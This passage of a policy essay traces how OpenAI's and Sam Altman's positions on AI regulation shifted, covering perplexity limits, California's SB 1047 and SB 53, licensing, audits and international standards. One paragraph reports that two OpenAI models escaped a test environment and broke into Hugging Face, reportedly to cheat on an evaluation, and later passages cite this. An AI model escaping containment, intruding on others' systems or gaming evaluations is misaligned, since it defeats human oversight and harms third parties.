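Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor models well enough to meet an agreed milestone. The proposal would limit development rather than trigger tests, though a regulator could use the same number as a trigger. Altman called Pachocki's post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

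The measure does register improvements that a count of operations would miss. OpenAI published scores for 13 models on unseen code from its own software. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

A perplexity threshold would miss improvements made after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the pretraining results of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three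 years apart, also differed little. A threshold just beyond GPT-4 would have missed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

A limit might also push developers to work more on reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open models at the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, capping perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

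Comparing models from different companies is also awkward. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy, and it probably is, because a tester can average over characters instead of tokens. It matters more that perplexity leaves out the effects of later training. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover those effects, and they would presumably include the capability tests that a threshold was meant to reserve for the most powerful models.

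### Does a high threshold answer the charge of regulatory capture?

Altman's threshold answers Calacanis's worry about the burden on startups well, but not his worry about OpenAI's political influence.

Few startups own close to $10 billion of computers. Open models, whose developers publish the weights, would also mostly be exempt. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, worth about $800 million at the example's prices. That training run used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which exceeded the European threshold, so Altman's suggestion was less strict on open models than European law.

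Lower thresholds are more likely to cover startups. David Sacks, another of the podcast's hosts and later an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a threshold of 10^25 could burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models near 10^27. A training run of 10^25 costs about $10 million on the assumptions above, which a well-funded startup can afford, so his worry is reasonable if compute is the only criterion. A revenue condition like SB 53's would remove most of that worry. But as TensorFeed points out, a business that builds on an exempt developer's open model gets none of the required safety disclosures and must do its own checking.

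A high threshold could still favour incumbents in other ways. The agency would probably depend on the companies it supervised for expertise, as the FAA does. Customers might prefer models that had passed the official tests to untested ones. A growing company would also become subject to the rules just as it became able to challenge the leaders, although a company that can afford a $10 billion computer can also afford some testing.

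The direct costs, however, would fall on the incumbents, and their smaller competitors would pay nothing. Mowshowitz noted in the week after the podcast that large technology companies were spending far more than anyone else on lobbying to avoid regulation. That is evidence against the idea that incumbents generally want rules, but a company that opposes most rules can still welcome one that suits it.

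Altman's suggestion would have placed no burden on OpenAI in May 2024, because OpenAI had no known model above the threshold either. Critics can fairly say that he was giving up nothing. His defenders can reply that he was talking about future systems, and that OpenAI has kept the same position now that its computers are far larger. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asks for mandatory rules for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and warns against rules that entrench incumbents or indirectly restrict open models.

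Exempting open models is harder to defend on safety grounds than on competition grounds. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that the agency finds in a $10 billion developer's model could appear about a year later in an open model that runs on home computers and that the agency wasn't required to test. Testing the first model would still give governments a warning, and perhaps a year to act on it.

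## Has OpenAI supported such testing when governments proposed it?

OpenAI has consistently supported voluntary government testing of its models. It opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made safety testing compulsory, but in 2026 it began supporting compulsory outside audits. Since the podcast, neither the company nor Altman has publicly backed requiring developers to get a public authority's approval before releasing a model, and Altman has argued against such a rule.

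### The fight over SB 1047

A week after the episode came out, Jan Leike explained why he had resigned from OpenAI, where he led research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was criticising the company's priorities rather than its views on regulation. But if he was right, the case for outside testing was stronger, because the public had less reason to rely on OpenAI's own tests.

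OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Wiener on 21 August, during the bill's last weeks in the legislature. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, praised the bill's aim of safe development and objected mainly to a state pursuing it. He argued that chemical and biological weapons are matters of national security and belong with federal agencies that have the expertise, and that states competing for the few available experts would spread them too thin. He also warned that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California, and suggested that states deal with biased hiring software, deepfakes and data centres instead.

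Kwon pointed to several bills in Congress, and to the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House, as the better route. The most relevant bill was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, a statutory basis but kept its standards voluntary. So OpenAI was asking for federal rules in place of state ones, but none of the federal measures it named would have required any developer to pass a safety test.

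Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to enforcement by the state's Attorney General and to a proposed Board of Frontier Models. But both objections concern who would enforce the duties, and Kwon did not object to the tests themselves.

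Two former employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), answered the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They wrote that they had left because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely, and said of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They pointed out that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and asked how firm those promises were if the company fought a law that would enforce them. They answered the federal argument by saying that Congress had shown no willingness to act and could override California's law if it ever did.

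An OpenAI spokesperson called this a "mischaracterization of our position", according to Digital Trends, and the company repeated that it preferred federal policy to a patchwork of state laws. Altman had told the *All-In* hosts much the same in May, so the letter did not reverse what he said on the podcast. But he had also asked for an agency that would make sure tests happened, and Kwon proposed nothing like that in his letter at any level of government.

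Eight days after the letter, OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test its models before release. Altman said it was important for this to happen at the national level. On 12 September he repeated the aircraft comparison in a television interview with Oprah Winfrey, saying government needed to work out how to test AI systems as it does aircraft and new medicines. Medicines make the comparison stronger, because a company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the regulator approves it. Again, he did not say whether a model that failed would have to stay off the market.

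### Altman gives up on licences

At the TED conference in April 2025, interviewer Chris Anderson reminded Altman of the licensing agency he had proposed to the Senate in 2023. "I don't think this is quite the right policy proposal," Altman said, explaining that he had since learned more about how government works. He still believed that very advanced models needed external safety testing, but suggested that the companies might design the framework themselves.

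On 8 May 2025 he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe into a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single light-touch federal framework and said that regulation should not slow the industry down. (Cruz's question had the same flaw as Friedberg's on the podcast. The EU AI Act places duties on the developers of the largest general-purpose models, but they don't need a regulator's consent to release one.)

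This was a change from 2023. Altman may have concluded that licensing would work badly, as he said at TED. He was also speaking to a Republican Senate and a new administration that had revoked the previous president's AI order in its first week, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from conviction.

OpenAI's formal positions in 2025 were consistent with Altman's. In March, it proposed to the White House that developers get relief from state laws on frontier models in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. In August, it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that it had "consistently argued" for federal guidelines. It asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

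OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53, the milder law that California passed after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require outside testing. This lobbying is harder to defend than the opposition to SB 1047 because SB 53 requires little beyond disclosure.

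In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI suggested that frontier labs agree on shared safety standards, and compared this to how society arrived at building codes and fire standards. Like the aircraft comparison, this one involves legally binding rules, but OpenAI proposed that companies agree among themselves.

### From funded testing to compulsory audits

In April 2026, Fortune reported an accusation of "regulatory nihilism" against OpenAI. The phrase seems too strong for a company that was asking for a better-funded public testing body, but it better describes OpenAI's view of what such a body should be allowed to do.

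On 3 June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on recent laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a stronger CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. Altman was in Washington that week. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, cited unnamed people familiar with his message who said he was urging Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model is released. He wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department, and more government scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Quartz (2026) reported that he also endorsed President Trump's order on voluntary review.

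In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. On the podcast, Altman had wanted tests to show that a system would not escape. These models escaped while OpenAI was testing them, so an aircraft-style check just before release would have come too late.

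The following month, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to better secure the whole development process. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs of complying could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he added that the safeguards might still be needed. SB 53's revenue condition exempts smaller developers from its risk-framework duties, so his concern depends on the rules being extended to more companies. OpenAI had made the point about costs to Newsom in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state requirements.

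On 9 September Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability, including common requirements for testing and independent assessment. He also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 would create standards for AI auditors. The other two cover children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could affect only whether the governor signed them.

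OpenAI's next endorsement came at an earlier stage of the legislative process. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). On 15 September, Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

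This is the closest OpenAI has come to backing the compulsory part of Altman's podcast proposal in a federal bill. Private auditors would do the checking, whereas Altman had proposed an international agency. An audit also doesn't by itself give anyone the power to stop a release, so OpenAI's position is compatible with what Altman told the Senate in 2025.

The bill had poor prospects. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported a day later that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November midterms. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had reached no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

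Altman had posted on 14 September that he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that OpenAI need not wait for one (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He said the company now wrote a "safety case", an argument that a model will be safe, before any training run it expected to raise capability significantly. Safety cases would address danger earlier than the tests he described on the podcast, but OpenAI would be judging them itself.

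The White House instead offered another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the executives at the meeting. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI can accept a voluntary pact while lobbying for a law, so its participation doesn't contradict its call for mandatory rules, but the pact gave Congress another reason to delay legislation.

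### An agency in place of detailed law

On *All-In*, Altman preferred an agency to detailed statutes because he thought any statute would soon be out of date. OpenAI has been fairly consistent in favoring an agency. In 2024 it wanted Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. In 2025 it asked California to accept a federal agreement as proof of compliance, and in 2026 it wanted to strengthen the institute, by then renamed CAISI.

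The agency's power has shrunk. CAISI can't order a company to do anything. An agency can replace detailed law only if it can set requirements itself, and in June 2026 Altman asked for more testers but opposed a power to withhold approval. Lehane's call in September for mandatory regulation "that can evolve as the technology does" is closer to the original idea, though he didn't say who would update the rules.

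OpenAI has become more willing to have details written into law. It wants companies to give prompt written notice when a model under development gets past another organisation's security controls without permission and reaches that organisation's protected systems or confidential information. Altman said in 2024 that lawmakers could not get such details right 12 months ahead. This duty responds to one kind of incident, and the Hugging Face break-in probably made it easy to write.

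### How far the international idea survived

Altman loosened the international part of his proposal within three months. In a Washington Post article in July 2024, he described a body like the IAEA as only one possible model, alongside a network of national AI safety institutes and an organisation like the one that coordinates internet addresses. OpenAI later argued in a post, *Keeping America out in front on AI*, that the United States needed a strong national framework before it could lead on international standards.

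OpenAI returned to the international idea in July 2026, when its call for a US-led international forum appeared in the Financial Times. In September, Lehane wrote that the company was "increasingly convinced" that compatible international standards would be necessary. On 21 September, OpenAI called for the United States to lead a coalition to coordinate these standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*).

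Two days later Altman briefed the UN Security Council. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), he asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reporting. He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

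This proposal goes further than the podcast, where Altman talked about testing systems but not about whether to train them. It is less demanding in that shared standards don't require an international agency to check compliance. It is also closer to how aviation works than the "international agency" he proposed in 2024. Verification would be the hard part, and a coalition without China would exclude some of the strongest developers.

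The Trump administration had made the larger version unrealistic. When the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected efforts by international bodies to exert centralised control over it. The administration explored a hotline with China on AI, but Trump turned down calls for the two countries to work together on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. An American company that wants international rules has reason to ask for a version its own government might join. That explains why OpenAI spoke of a US-led coalition in 2026, but not why Altman was already backing away from an IAEA for AI in July 2024, under a president who favoured international cooperation on AI safety.

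### Two ways to read the record

Critics can argue that OpenAI backs regulation until it is imminent, then resists it. SB 1047 fits this pattern well, and the lobbying against SB 53 fits it better. OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory federal rules also fits, because it came just as Congress was running out of time to pass any. Critics can also point to the political spending of Brockman, OpenAI's president, although it is not company policy. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that he helps to fund a super PAC, a political fund that can spend without limit on elections, which is seeking a national framework that would override state AI laws.

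OpenAI's defenders can argue that it has always wanted narrow national or international rules for frontier models, and asked for more as the models became more dangerous. Altman said in May 2024 that he distrusted state laws and wanted to spare startups, and the company has repeated both points since. OpenAI made its demands of August and September 2026 after its own models had escaped. One of them, Lehane's call for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, could cost the company far more than an audit would.

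The critics' emphasis on distance does not easily explain the request to toughen SB 53, because that law was already in force and already applied to OpenAI. Stan argues that OpenAI cares less about where the rules come from than about "who holds the pen". A company that wanted to write the rules would resist a bill that others had drafted and then propose its own amendments. This explains more of the record than distance does, although OpenAI also endorsed bills it had not written, and Lehane promised to support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed".

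The defenders' account doesn't fit the years before 2026 well. Between May 2023 and May 2025, models became far more capable, while Altman went from asking for licences to calling prior approval disastrous. If growing capabilities had been driving his demands, those demands should have become stricter. A change of mind about licensing could explain the reversal, but not why OpenAI also fought a disclosure law in 2025, when its models were stronger than the ones Altman had wanted licensed in 2023.
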